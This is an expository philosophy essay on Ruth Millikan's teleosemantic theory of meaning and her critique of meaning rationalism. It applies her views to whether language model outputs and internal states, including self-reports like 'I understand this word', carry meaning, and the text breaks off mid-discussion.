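# Ruth Millikan's "White Queen Psychology": meaning rationalism and what AI self-reports can show

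## Millikan's 1993 book and its theory of meaning

Ruth Garrett Millikan (born 1933) is an American philosopher of mind, language and biology who taught for most of her career at the University of Connecticut. She studied under the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars at Yale, where she received her doctorate in 1969. She became known for explaining what thoughts and words mean by what earlier instances of them did for the creatures that used them.

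Millikan set out this account in her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Her second, *White Queen Psychology and Other Essays for Alice* (1993), defends the account and applies it to psychology, the theory of knowledge and the study of behavior. Chemero (1994) counted five new papers among its fourteen and found most of the collection easier to read than its "notoriously impenetrable" predecessor. The last paper is an 84-page essay, "White Queen Psychology; or, The Last Myth of the Given". In it, Millikan attacks what she calls meaning rationalism, the view that thinkers can tell by reflection alone that their thoughts have meaning and what that meaning is. The subtitle alludes to Sellars, who used "the Myth of the Given" for the idea that some knowledge comes to the mind directly, without support from anything else a person knows. Millikan considers the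 belief that we know our own meanings in this way to be the last remaining form of that myth.

The title comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice protests that "one can't believe impossible things". The White Queen replies that Alice hasn't had enough practice. She says that at Alice's age she practised for half an hour a day, and sometimes believed six impossible things before breakfast. Philosophers have tended to agree with Alice. According to *Thinking Impossible Things* (2002), it is rather common to hold that nobody can properly believe, or even imagine, what is impossible.

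Millikan agrees with the White Queen that people can believe impossible things, and she thinks they can do so while reasoning perfectly well. Suppose someone believes that Mark Twain piloted riverboats and that Samuel Clemens never did. Twain was Clemens, so on Millikan's view of meaning the two beliefs contradict each other. But the believer couldn't discover this by reflection alone, because they don't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. Krista Lawlor (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Millikan, Ruth Garrett*, reports Millikan's conclusion that there is nothing rationally wrong with believing contradictions. Whether she is right depends on what meaning is, and Millikan begins her account of meaning with hearts and can openers rather than thoughts.

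### Functions and signals

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defines an item's purpose by its history rather than its present ability. A heart too diseased to pump is still for pumping, and a can opener that doesn't work is still for opening cans. Very roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists today because they did F. Hearts exist now because earlier hearts circulated blood. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so it is not part of what hearts are for.

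An item need not perform its function often. Hardly any sperm fertilize an egg, as Chemero points out, but sperm exist because a few did. Millikan calls the circumstances that explain such successes "Normal conditions", with a capital N. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, define them as the conditions that a minimal, general explanation of past successes has to mention. "Normal" in this sense does not mean average. For sperm, the Normal conditions include an egg within reach, which is very unusual.

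The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a thing's function as what it contributes to a larger system, regardless of the thing's history. By that definition, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle. Millikan finds this notion useful but thinks it leaves out purpose. Clouds are not *for* making rain, so a cloud that drifts past without raining has not failed. She needs a notion of function that allows for failure, because a theory of meaning has to allow for error.

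The simplest example of how a signal gets its meaning is a beaver's tail slap. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail, and the others in the colony make for safety. In Ryder and colleagues' analysis, the slapping beaver, or the mechanism in it that makes the slap, is the producer of the signal. The beavers within earshot, or the mechanisms in them that respond, are its consumers. The slap has the function of getting the hearers away from danger, since that effect explains why slapping and fleeing survived as a pair. Fleeing only helped when there was danger, so the presence of danger is a Normal condition for the hearers' response to do its job, and the slap represents this condition.

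If a beaver slaps its tail in response to a drifting log, the beavers that hear it bolt and gain nothing. The slap still means danger, because it gets its meaning from the earlier slaps that saved lives, so in this case it is false. A cruder theory, on which a signal means whatever regularly causes it, has trouble explaining this error. If logs set off slaps often enough, the slap would come to mean "danger or log" and would be true. Chemero gives a laboratory example in which a frog snaps at BB pellets. The frog's internal signal means that there is a fly here now, so it is false when the frog faces a pellet, however many pellets the experimenter rolls past. Even if nine out of ten slaps were responses to logs, the slap would keep its meaning as long as the slaps at real danger explained why the habit lasted.

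Millikan has to explain why a beaver's slap means "danger here" and not "oxygen here." Fleeing beavers need oxygen, and it was present at every successful escape in the past, so it is as much a Normal condition as danger is. She answers that a representation belongs to a system of possible signals, which a "mapping rule" pairs with possible states of the world so that changes in the signal match changes in the state. The time and place of the slap match the time and place of the danger, so a slap at dusk by the dam goes with danger at dusk by the dam. Nothing about oxygen varies with the slaps in this way, so the slap does not mean "oxygen here."

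The rule is easier to see in honeybees, which dance in the hive to direct other bees to nectar. If the dance changes in a certain way, the indicated spot shifts in a matching way relative to the hive and the sun. Dances could be paired with places by any number of rules, including one that put every flower ten degrees off, but only one rule helps explain how the watching bees got fed by turning a dance into a direction of flight. That rule gives the dance its meaning. Nicholas Shea, in an essay that Ryder and colleagues introduce, argues that a one-to-one match is too weak a relation to explain what Millikan wants it to explain, though he offers this as a friendly amendment.

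Beaver tail slaps and bee dances both report something and direct the hearer to do something. In human thought and language, different representations mostly do these two jobs. Beliefs and statements resemble the reporting half, while desires and commands resemble the directing half. The content of a desire or command is the state of affairs that it has the function of bringing about.

Millikan's emphasis on the consumer can give odd results. Certain bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them away from surface water, where the oxygen would poison them. The magnetosomes respond only to magnetism, but on Millikan's account their function concerns oxygen. Most people can accept that result, but Paul Pietroski offers a harder case. He imagines a creature that responds to the light of dawn with an inner state which, on Millikan's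 theory, means "no predators this way", though the creature cannot detect predators. Peter Godfrey-Smith takes the general worry to be that content may be arbitrarily remote from what the producer can track. Millikan replies that a sign and its subject often share a cause without directly interacting, as with beliefs about the future, and that Pietroski's case sounds wrong partly because it credits a whole animal with content that belongs to some mechanism inside it.

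Karen Neander prefers to start from the producer. She proposes that sensory systems have the function of making states that carry information about what caused them. Millikan responds with the example of someone who infers from bad evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and happens to be right. The belief carries no information about Dennett, but it is true, and it serves the believer as well as any other true belief would. She concludes that selection favored true representations, however they were produced. This seems a better reply than the one to Pietroski, which attributes the strange content to a part of the creature instead of the creature itself, but does not eliminate it.

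Most human thoughts, unlike the signals discussed so far, are not copies of earlier ones, so Millikan needs a second way for an item to acquire a function. If a device has the function of doing F by making things, then whatever it makes for that end has F as a "derived" proper function. For example, a chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of matching the animal to whatever it is sitting on. On a surface no chameleon has met before, the mechanism produces a pattern that is new to the species but still has the function of hiding the animal from predators. Similarly, a dance can direct bees to a patch that no bee has visited, and a brain that evolved to learn can form thoughts about things its owner's ancestors never encountered. Intentions also pass on functions. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver that someone picks up to drive a particular screw gets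 that function from the user's intention.

Devices working in bad conditions sometimes turn out defective products, and Millikan stresses that these products keep their derived functions even when they cannot perform them. A sick chameleon's botched pattern is still camouflage, though bad. In the same way, a new thought can be false.

### Externalism and Swampman

So nobody could tell what a signal means by examining only the signal or the animal that makes it. This is externalism, the view that what a thought or word means depends partly on facts outside the thinker's head. The standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the stuff in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. A visitor from Earth would call it water and be wrong, although nothing in the visitor's head would reveal the mistake. Millikan's externalism goes further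 than most. In the 1993 book she says that a person out for a walk isn't carrying a complete cognitive system, just as a person with a dime in one pocket isn't carrying the U.S. monetary system.

Swampman, a case Donald Davidson invented in 1987, is the hardest test of this theory. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a perfect physical copy of him. The copy moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one notices the change. Davidson held that the copy has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes, because it has never met any of the people or things it appears to talk about. Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and reached the same verdict for a different reason. Her double lacks thoughts because it has no evolutionary history,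 and so none of its parts has a function. Millikan (1996) says in *On Swampkinds* that making good cannibal soup would be as much the function of Swampman's brain as thinking.

According to the 1996 paper, what a thought refers to depends on both kinds of history. A person's own past supplies the particular things they think about, such as a wife or a friend. The brain's evolutionary past determines how that personal past settles what each thought refers to.

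Millikan challenges the view that Swampman can think about Davidson's wife without having a past. On this view, his thoughts may be about her because he is disposed to respond to her as he responds to no one else. But he might respond the same way to other women. He may one day mistake her sister Elise for her in the garden and never find out. A double of the wife may be living in Australia, and he would greet that woman just as warmly if she came to Berkeley. To exclude such responses, one has to say that they happen outside normal conditions, and Millikan asks what "normal" could mean for a creature with no species and no past. For ordinary people, that depends on how evolution built their faculties and how experience tuned them, but Swampman has neither to appeal to. Millikan openly puts the burden of proof on her opponents. To show how hard it is to meet, she argues that several ways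 of limiting the relevant responses fail, which makes this a strong challenge but not a proof.

Many philosophers conclude instead that the theory is wrong, because Swampman obviously thinks. Millikan had already given an answer in 1989. Her definition of function is a theoretical one, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and invented counterexamples do not refute definitions of that sort. Acid turns litmus paper red, but that is not what makes it an acid. Likewise, intricacy is an excellent sign of purpose, because anything in the real world as intricate as a person has the right kind of history. Swampman has the intricacy without the history, so anyone who insists that it has purposes is mistaking the sign for what it indicates.

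Millikan (2010) later made the point more generally in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*. She argues that when speakers pass on the meanings of basic empirical words, they do not pass on shared criteria for applying them. If so, philosophers who consult their own sense of when the word "thought" applies learn something about their own habits and little about thought. On this view, the Swampman objection is an example of this mistake.

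The warning against intuitions is circular, because it relies on the theory that the intuitions were supposed to test. Millikan admits this in the 1989 paper, where she says that her account of theoretical definitions ultimately rests on the notion of proper function. She also says that the theory's usefulness in explaining real cases can support it from outside the circle. She has continued to defend the notion, and her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a 2024 article called "Rescuing Proper Functions".

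### Language models and self-reports

Language models have a very different kind of history. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or fragment of a word. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust through training rather than write by hand. At first the program predicts the next fragment in enormous quantities of text, most of it written by humans, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. Later the developers have it answer questions and carry out tasks, and they reward the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, which makes similar answers more likely. A self-report is a statement by a person or a language model about its own states, such as "I understand this word".

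## Why Millikan denies that thinkers can know from within what they mean

Millikan thinks people can be wrong about whether they mean anything by a word, and about whether they mean the same thing by it as they did yesterday. She also thinks reflection alone would not correct these mistakes. Her view conflicts with the natural thought that someone who says "I understand this word" may be wrong about the world but can't be wrong about either of these things.

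Rump (2018), in *On the Use and Abuse of Teleology for Life*, quotes the definition of meaning rationalism from her 1993 essay. It is the "traditional but unargued assumption" that on some level, sameness and difference in a person's psychology automatically keep step with sameness and difference in meaning. The essay divides the view into three claims, which Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, quotes in full. They concern what a rational person can tell a priori, meaning by reflection alone, without evidence from experience of the world. Millikan rejects all of them, and each has its own kind of counterexample:

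- A rational person can tell a priori whether two of their thoughts have the same meaning. Double thoughts are the trouble here. In a case of Saul Kripke's, a man hears the pianist Paderewski play, and later hears a politician called Paderewski at a rally. He takes them for two people, but the pianist was also prime minister of Poland. On Millikan's view, his two thoughts have the same content.
- A rational person can tell a priori whether a single thought has more than one meaning. But suppose someone knows Dr. Peters for some time and then, without realizing it, starts to meet his identical twin, who is also a Dr. Peters. This person now has an equivocal thought, which runs two men together.
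- A rational person can tell a priori whether a thought has any meaning at all. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. There is no such substance, so their thoughts of it were empty, though they presumably seemed as meaningful as thoughts of air.

Chemero reports that in the essay Millikan also distinguishes three varieties of meaning rationalism, which differ over what makes two propositions the same, and argues against each on externalist grounds.

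### Objects outside the mind

Millikan, in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, gives a short version of the argument. She assumes naturalism, by which she means that minds are part of nature and that people must learn about them on the same general principles as they learn about everything else. The rest goes roughly as follows:

1. The things people first think about, such as other people and rivers, are in the world and not in the mind.
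2. Whatever happens inside the mind when someone thinks of such a thing does not logically depend on the thing. It could have happened even if the thing had never existed.
3. So inspecting what happens inside can't guarantee that the thought has an object, or that no other thought of theirs has the same object. On at least some views of reference, it can't guarantee that the thought has only one object either.

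This argument doesn't rely on proper functions. Millikan points out that it works just as well if thoughts are about things because they resemble those things or contain descriptions that fit them. Readers who rejected her theory of meaning because of Swampman therefore still have to answer the argument.

Meaning rationalists might answer that reflection reveals more than the inner part of the act. Bertrand Russell held that in genuine thought the object itself is before the mind, and if so, the thinker could hardly fail to notice whether it was there. Millikan replies that an object's presence is not the same as knowledge of it. Knowing about a tree does not consist in the tree's being there, and a naturalist has no reason to treat things in the mind differently. This seems right to me about what naturalism requires, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects naturalism about the mind.

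A more popular response accepts that objects are outside the mind but looks for some other part of meaning inside it. On this view, people may think of objects through their properties, as when someone thinks of Paderewski as the man who played the piano last night. But the properties of outside things are also outside the mind. Doctors once used "bilious" to describe a temperament supposedly caused by excess bile, and Millikan says that the word, in that sense, corresponds to no real property.

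Other philosophers turn to "narrow meaning", the part of a thought's meaning that is in the head. The visitor to Twin Earth and a local resident may be alike inside, although one thinks of water and the other of a different liquid. They could share a rule that determines what a thought is about from the thinker's surroundings, so that it is about water on Earth and the other liquid on Twin Earth. The visitor might then be unable to tell which liquid the thought is about, but could still know the rule a priori, and so know that the thought means something.

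Millikan answers that even a meaningless sound has a rule of this kind. If a community used the sound as somebody's name, it would refer to that person, so there is a rule from the sound's surroundings to objects. It doesn't follow that the sound means anything now. Likewise, an inner state might need the right history before it counts as a thought, and whether it does is a question for an empirical theory of thought. She adds that a thinker who was sure only of narrow meanings would be like someone who thinks "this is thus" instead of "grass is green" and can't tell whether they are pointing at anything.

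Meaning rationalism was supposed to assure thinkers that their thoughts are about something, and narrow meaning doesn't give them that assurance. Narrow meaning may still be useful for other purposes, such as explaining why the visitor and the resident both reach for a glass when they are thirsty.

David Braddon-Mitchell defends a related view, that a competent speaker can reflect on a word and work out a description that goes with it, such as "the actual drinkable stuff that fills the rivers and lakes" for "water". As Ryder and colleagues describe the exchange, Millikan objects that speakers share no such description, and Braddon-Mitchell largely concedes this. A child, a paleontologist and Helen Keller would each identify a weasel differently. Braddon-Mitchell hopes that people's willingness to defer to experts would bring their descriptions closer together. Millikan replies that speakers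 coordinate on the thing they are talking about, and usually have no idea how other people identify it.

### Contradictions and rational people

The man in Kripke's case believes that Paderewski the pianist is a great musician and that Paderewski the politician is not. On Millikan's view, he contradicts himself without reasoning badly, like the person who believes opposite things of Twain and Clemens. He will also misjudge what is possible. It seems to him that the pianist could be on stage in Warsaw while the politician is asleep in Paris, but they are the same man, who can't be in both places at once. Millikan concludes that nobody can know a priori what is logically possible.

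That conclusion may be too strong. Someone could have a reason that doesn't depend on experience to think something is possible, even if experience might later overturn it. If a priori knowledge requires only this kind of fallible justification, some of it could still be possible without meaning rationalism, but the guarantee would be lost.

Gottlob Frege's theory of meaning seems designed to prevent this kind of contradiction. "Cicero is Tully" can be news to someone, while "Cicero is Cicero" can't. Frege explained the difference by saying that the two names have different "senses", or modes of presenting the same man, and that thoughts consist of senses. On this view, the man at the rally has two different thoughts that don't contradict each other. Struble quotes Millikan's complaint that this begs the question. The two names obviously affect people differently, but that might be because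 the mind has two labels for one man, with the same content. In *Images of Identity*, Millikan traces the notion of modes of presentation to two assumptions she rejects. One is that how a mind reacts to its own thoughts has no bearing on what they are about, and the other is that the content of thoughts is internal.

Struble answers that Frege did argue for his position, on the grounds that signs are arbitrary and so a mere difference in their shape could not explain why "Cicero is Tully" is informative. Struble also doubts that Frege held the crude view Millikan attributes to him. Millikan says that she is no Frege scholar and is addressing Frege as philosophers have mostly understood him. I would not rely on her for the history, but the view she attacks has real defenders.

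Boghossian's *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* explains the problem with giving up transparency. People can go wrong because they lack information about the world or because they mishandle what they have, and only mishandling it is irrational. If someone secretly put your brain in a vat last night, you have many false beliefs this morning, but you aren't irrational. On a traditional account, handling information well includes avoiding simple contradictions and fallacies, which a rational person can do just by thinking. If you needed evidence about the world to find out whether two of your thoughts contradict each other, it would be hard to separate ignorance from irrationality.

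In his main example, someone secretly moves a traveler between Earth and Twin Earth, and the traveler stays in each place long enough to pick up the local concepts. The traveler reasons that whoever floats on water gets wet, that the tenor Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore once got wet. If the first premise is about the liquid on Twin Earth and the second, a memory from home, is about water, the argument is invalid, and the traveler can't discover this by reflection. So these three claims can't all be true: rational people can avoid simple fallacies by reflection, the traveler can't avoid them that way, and the traveler is rational.

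Different philosophers give up different ones. Tyler Burge thinks memory preserves content during reasoning, so that the traveler's argument contains no hidden shifts. Roy Sorensen denies that the traveler is rational and says that being rational can be a matter of luck. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye, like Millikan, deny that rational people can always avoid simple fallacies by reflection. Sainsbury and Tye first suggested that the traveler is rational because he rationally believes that the argument is in order. Boghossian replies that this belief would itself contain concepts, and the same question would arise about them. They then proposed that the traveler merely "treats" the two concepts as the same, without any belief about them. Boghossian has some sympathy for this, but asks when the treatment is justified. He mentions a television pundit who said that he had been on welfare and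 food stamps and that no one had helped him. The pundit also treated his thoughts as consistent, but had no excuse for doing so.

Millikan calls it a "rather peculiar assumption" that two different objects always require two different thoughts. She thinks the traveler instead ends up with one equivocal thought of both liquids, just as she herself mixes up two new students every semester. The traveler's argument still fails to establish its conclusion, so Millikan's account doesn't remove Boghossian's problem, but it makes the case look less exotic.

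Struble looks for a middle position. He says content is "translucent", meaning that in any normal situation a rational person can avoid equivocation by reflection alone. If someone replaced all the tigers around you with an identical-looking species, you might confuse the two and still be rational, but he considers such cases very abnormal. He too gives up the three claims, because reflection can't tell you whether your situation is normal. He and Millikan disagree about whether ordinary reasoning has a priori support, and the answer depends partly on how abnormal the failures are. Twins and new students are not rare. Boghossian himself notes that on some externalist views, people would acquire such twinned concepts whenever they drifted between communities that use a word differently.

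Cynthia and Graham Macdonald worry that if people know as little about their own meanings as Millikan says, it is hard to see how their actions and speech could be rational. They propose an externalist version of Frege's senses, borrowed from John McDowell, which would put a thinker in direct contact with objects. Millikan answers that psychology can do without senses. The man at the rally applauds the pianist and boos the politician because he has two ways of recognizing Paderewski and hasn't connected them. This explains his behavior, but it leaves open whether he controls what he means as much as the Macdonalds want.

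McDowell objects to Millikan's description of rationality as a norm of a "head-world system", which he finds "grotesque" if it implies that the environment does some of the thinking. According to McDowell, the environment helps to make thinking possible, but the person does the thinking. He is surely right about who does the thinking, but Millikan's argument doesn't depend on the environment doing any of it. The traveler does all the reasoning alone, and whether the reasoning is valid still depends on which liquid was in the lake.

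### Knowing what one is thinking of

Millikan agrees with the complaint that the best-known versions of externalism leave people with no way to know what they are thinking, or whether they are really thinking at all. Her own answer begins from Russell's principle that nobody can make a judgment without knowing what it is about. In *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, she asks what sort of knowledge this could be. If thinking of Alice required knowing *that* I am thinking of Alice, I would have to think of Alice again to know that, which would require knowing that I was doing so, and so on without end. I could then never think of Alice at all, so the knowledge must be a skill.

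The skill is recognizing when two of one's thoughts are of the same thing. Millikan calls using it "coidentifying". If I see a woman up the street and take her to be Alice, I coidentify my thought of that woman with my thought of Alice, and I learn that Alice is out walking. If I hear the next day that the mayor is in Washington, and I take Alice to be the mayor, I learn where Alice is. In both cases I can only connect one thought of Alice with another, and I never check a thought against Alice herself.

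People do this whenever they draw a conclusion from two premises. Someone who knows that Bill is older than Sam and that Tom is younger than Sam can infer that Bill is older than Tom, but only by treating both thoughts of Sam as being about the same man. They don't have to judge that the thoughts match, or even have the concept of a thought.

Millikan uses "coidentifying" for attempts as well as successes, so someone who takes the second Dr. Peters for the first has coidentified mistakenly. Like other skills, coidentifying comes in degrees. Someone who knows how to cook may still burn dinner, and a parent who can recognize a daughter by her face, footsteps or handwriting would still be fooled by some disguise. Millikan concludes that people usually know what they are thinking of, but never perfectly.

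This suggests an answer to Boghossian's question about the pundit, although Millikan doesn't give it herself. A skill can fail because its owner uses it carelessly or because the conditions for using it are missing. The pundit could easily have noticed that welfare is help, whereas the traveler used a good skill in a place where it could not work, as a good driver might skid on invisible ice. If so, irrationality still differs from bad luck, but people can't always tell by reflection alone which of the two led to their mistake.

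Millikan's further claim that there are no identity judgments in thought is harder to accept. On her view, someone who accepts that Cicero is Tully merges two mental files rather than acquiring a new belief, and everything in either file becomes information about one man. Struble objects with the case of a climber on a cliff who sees two stretches of rope and knows that only one rope is fixed to the rock. The climber thinks that if this rope is that rope, it will hold her, and otherwise it won't. She is plainly thinking about an identity, though she hasn't merged any files yet.

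Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan does give the sentence "A is B" a truth condition: that "A" and "B" refer to the same thing. This helps with the climber's words but not obviously with her thoughts, so I think Struble's objection succeeds. But it doesn't weaken the attack on meaning rationalism, because the climber is rational and still can't tell by reflection whether her two thoughts are about the same rope.

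### Testing concepts with thermometers

This skill can fail without warning, so Millikan also needs to explain how people find and correct their mistakes. She argues that they check whether independent ways of making the same judgment agree.

Suppose a mercury thermometer, a gas thermometer and a metal-strip thermometer all read 40 degrees in the same tank of water. Their agreement is evidence that the water is at 40 degrees, and also that temperature exists and "40 degrees" picks out something real. If two thermometers disagree, something is wrong with at least one. If nobody could build thermometers that agreed, we would have no reason to believe in temperature.

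The test doesn't require a theory of heat or knowledge of what gives thoughts their content. Most people who buy a thermometer don't know how it works, and Millikan thinks their concept of temperature is as well grounded as a physicist's. The senses provide the same sort of check, as when a box that looks cubical also feels cubical and still looks cubical from the other side of the room. Such perceptions don't always agree. After staring at a waterfall for a minute, a person who looks at a rock will see it as both moving and still.

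Each kind of defect has a typical symptom. People can usually apply an empty concept from only a few points of view. Millikan illustrates this with Sellars's story of a shopkeeper who sees a necktie as green under electric light and blue outdoors, and wonders whether electricity changes its color. If nobody can detect the supposed change in any other way, there is no evidence that it is real.

An equivocal concept produces contradictions that vary with how one approaches the object. Dr. Peters remembers your operation when you meet him at the hospital but has never heard of it when you meet him at the gym. Ryder and colleagues give the example of jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Facts about jade collected from samples of both will conflict. A double concept produces too much agreement, since whatever is true of the pianist also turns out to be true of the politician.

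To notice a contradiction, a person must be able to tell that something is *not* so, and merely failing to see that it is so isn't enough. In the dark, I can't see that an apple is red, but I can't see that it isn't red either. To see that it isn't red, I need to be able to see that it is another color, such as green. We therefore have to test concepts in groups, along with their contraries. But the groups can be small, and Millikan thinks this lets her avoid the view of W. V. Quine and others that experience tests only whole bodies of theory.

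The test is more reliable when the methods are more independent. Two thermometers with the same design fault will agree and both be wrong. Similarly, if the Peters twins keep each other well informed, their patient may never notice anything odd. Millikan is explaining how people make their concepts clear, as one might explain how they focus their eyes, and she allows that a mind could become confused in a way it can't reason its way out of.

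### Thoughts about one's own thoughts

To say sincerely "I understand this word", people must have thoughts about their own thoughts, which they don't need in order to recognize Alice or compare two thermometers. Millikan cites evidence that children speak fluently well before they can think about thinking. She treats how a thinker who has a thought comes to represent correctly that they have it as a separate problem, which externalists and their opponents share. Even if meaning were entirely in the head, a thinker would still need a concept of thought and some reliable way of applying it to themselves.

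Burge has shown how part of this step could be secure. Anyone who thinks "I am thinking that water is wet" is thereby thinking that water is wet, so the thought makes itself true. It also gets its content from the thought it is about, so the two can't differ in content, even on Twin Earth. Millikan doesn't dispute this. Rump notes that she doesn't deny that people have privileged access to their own mental states and cites Burge's paper on the subject with approval.

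But self-verifying thoughts don't support the three claims. The man at the rally can correctly think that he is thinking of the pianist, and then that he is thinking of the politician, without discovering that they are the same man. Similarly, a chemist who thinks "I am thinking about phlogiston" can't tell from that thought whether it has content. As Millikan points out, someone who can't tell a priori whether a thought has content can't tell a priori whether a thought about its content has any.

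## Whether a language model's words and internal states mean anything on Millikan's theory

Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "I understand what 'weasel' means." It raises three separate questions:

1. Do the words have a public meaning, so that the sentence is true or false?
2. Is anything inside the model about weasels?
3. If so, did those internal states bring the sentence about?

Whether a language model's words mean anything and whether its internal states do are separate questions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine someone with ordinary beliefs and desires who pronounces French sentences phonetically without knowing French. That person has a mind whether or not the sentences mean anything when they say them. Conversely, a sign at a zoo can state a fact about weasels although nothing inside the sign is about anything.

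Only evidence about how models produce their reports can answer the third question. The other two depend heavily on what meaning is. Millikan worked out her theory decades before today's language models, so other philosophers have had to apply it to them.

### Words with a history

Millikan thinks a word survives because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains her notion of a "stabilizing function", the effect on hearers that keeps a word in use. People keep saying "weasel" because it gets hearers to think about weasels, and hearers keep responding that way because, often enough, the speaker is talking about weasels. Grammatical forms have stabilizing functions too. Statements serve to give hearers true beliefs, and commands serve to get hearers to comply.

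A word keeps its function even when a particular use fails, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Someone who mentions a weasel to an empty room has still used a word for weasels. Because the function comes from the word's history, the word doesn't need any particular thought behind each use.

Grindrod argues that the outputs of language models are meaningful because a word's usual purpose helps explain why the model produces it. The training text records people using words for their usual purposes, and a model that learns where words turn up also picks up on why people put them there. In Hilary Putnam's example, by contrast, an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, and the usual purpose of the words has nothing to do with the ant's path.

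Grindrod does not extend this to a much cruder program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before, because the program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use words as they do. This seems too strict on Millikan's theory, since the crude program also copies its words from human writing, where they appear because they worked. It may be better to say that its words have meanings but its strings rarely amount to statements. A language model's words have meanings on either view.

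The word "I" is harder to interpret than "weasel". Grindrod leaves open what fixes the reference of context-dependent words such as "that", and "I" is one of them. In conversation, "I" refers to the speaker, but the speaker of the chatbot's sentence could be the network, which may be running thousands of conversations at once, or the assistant character that its developers trained it to present. Even if "weasel" has its ordinary meaning, it is unclear whether the sentence is about the network's understanding or the character's.

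### The objection from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. In their main example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment. They conclude that her intention must have determined what "bat" meant.

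They think the point applies to all words, because any string of marks has endless possible interpretations and something has to select one. The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models don't have even this much. Software first cuts the text into fragments, which often don't match units of meaning. The software gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it means the animal or the club. Training then rewards the model only for predicting fragments. The same kind of network could learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the codes marks them as words.

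The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod explains, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, that later layers of the network revise each word's code to reflect the words around it. "Bat" can therefore end up with one code in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket. These later codes are at least candidates for the sort of concept that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

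Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give a different, externalist answer, arguing that a model can borrow a name's reference from people who use the name. Their example is a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. She knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim, she says something false about him, because she has borrowed the name from people who use it for Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing also requires an intention. As Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

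*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) defends an externalism that doesn't need this intention. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it proposes that a system can refer to the main causal source of the relevant information in its training. They object that millions of people share the name Muhammad, so if a famous boxer were the main source, a model that gave another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

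Millikan's theory suggests how to interpret both "bat" and "Muhammad". Two words are spelled "bat", each with its own history, and a particular use belongs to whichever history explains it. Sita uses the word because she is thinking about the animal, so her intention matters, but only as one way of connecting a use to a history. When a model answers that bats are flying mammals, it does so because of what people have written about the animals. Likewise, the name appears in the credit report because of the customer's file, not the boxer.

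Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, models trained on the two languages would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to what makes text intelligible. But an externalist can accept that the two models are internally identical and still say that their words mean different things, as with the visitor and the local on Twin Earth.

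The argument's remaining claim is that every meaningful use of a word needs an intention behind it. Millikan rejects this for human speech as well, so the argument can't persuade anyone who accepts her account of language.

### Designers' intentions

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that meaning requires a purpose, but argues that a language model gets its purpose from the people who built it. Wheeler imagines a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Wheeler holds that each message refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the bank's staff and programmers are enough for the name to refer. Wheeler argues that a language model similarly has a proper function its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences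 relevant to people's questions.

This fits Millikan's view that intentions can pass on functions, as with the screwdriver. But the designers' intention seems too general to settle what "weasel" refers to. The bank's message reaches the right Samuel because he once filled in a form. No such form links "weasel" to weasels, so the connection has to come from what people wrote about them.

Wheeler disagrees with part of this, holding that the training text supplies only data about word sequences, much as someone could count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. But Wheeler accepts that a model's outputs have meaning only because people wrote the training text intentionally. The designers' purpose can explain why an answer counts as a success or a failure, but what the answer is about still seems to depend on the history of the words.

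On Millikan's theory, "weasel" in the chatbot's sentence very probably has its usual meaning, so the sentence is a claim about understanding. That claim may be false.

### Training as a source of function

An internal state needs its own function and a consumer that uses it to have meaning. Being a copy of a public word isn't enough. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can supply the function. Natural selection preserves traits that help animals reproduce, and training preserves arrangements of a model's parameters that reduce prediction error. An arrangement therefore has the function of doing whatever it did to reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the parameters toward lower error.

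They seem to be right, since Millikan's definition concerns why an item lasted, not where the variation came from. Her definition also requires copying, and training arguably meets this condition because each round starts from the numbers the previous one left, and developers then install copies of the models that perform well. Nicholas Shea's version of the theory counts learning from feedback as a source of success conditions in its own right. Williams (2025) uses this version in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

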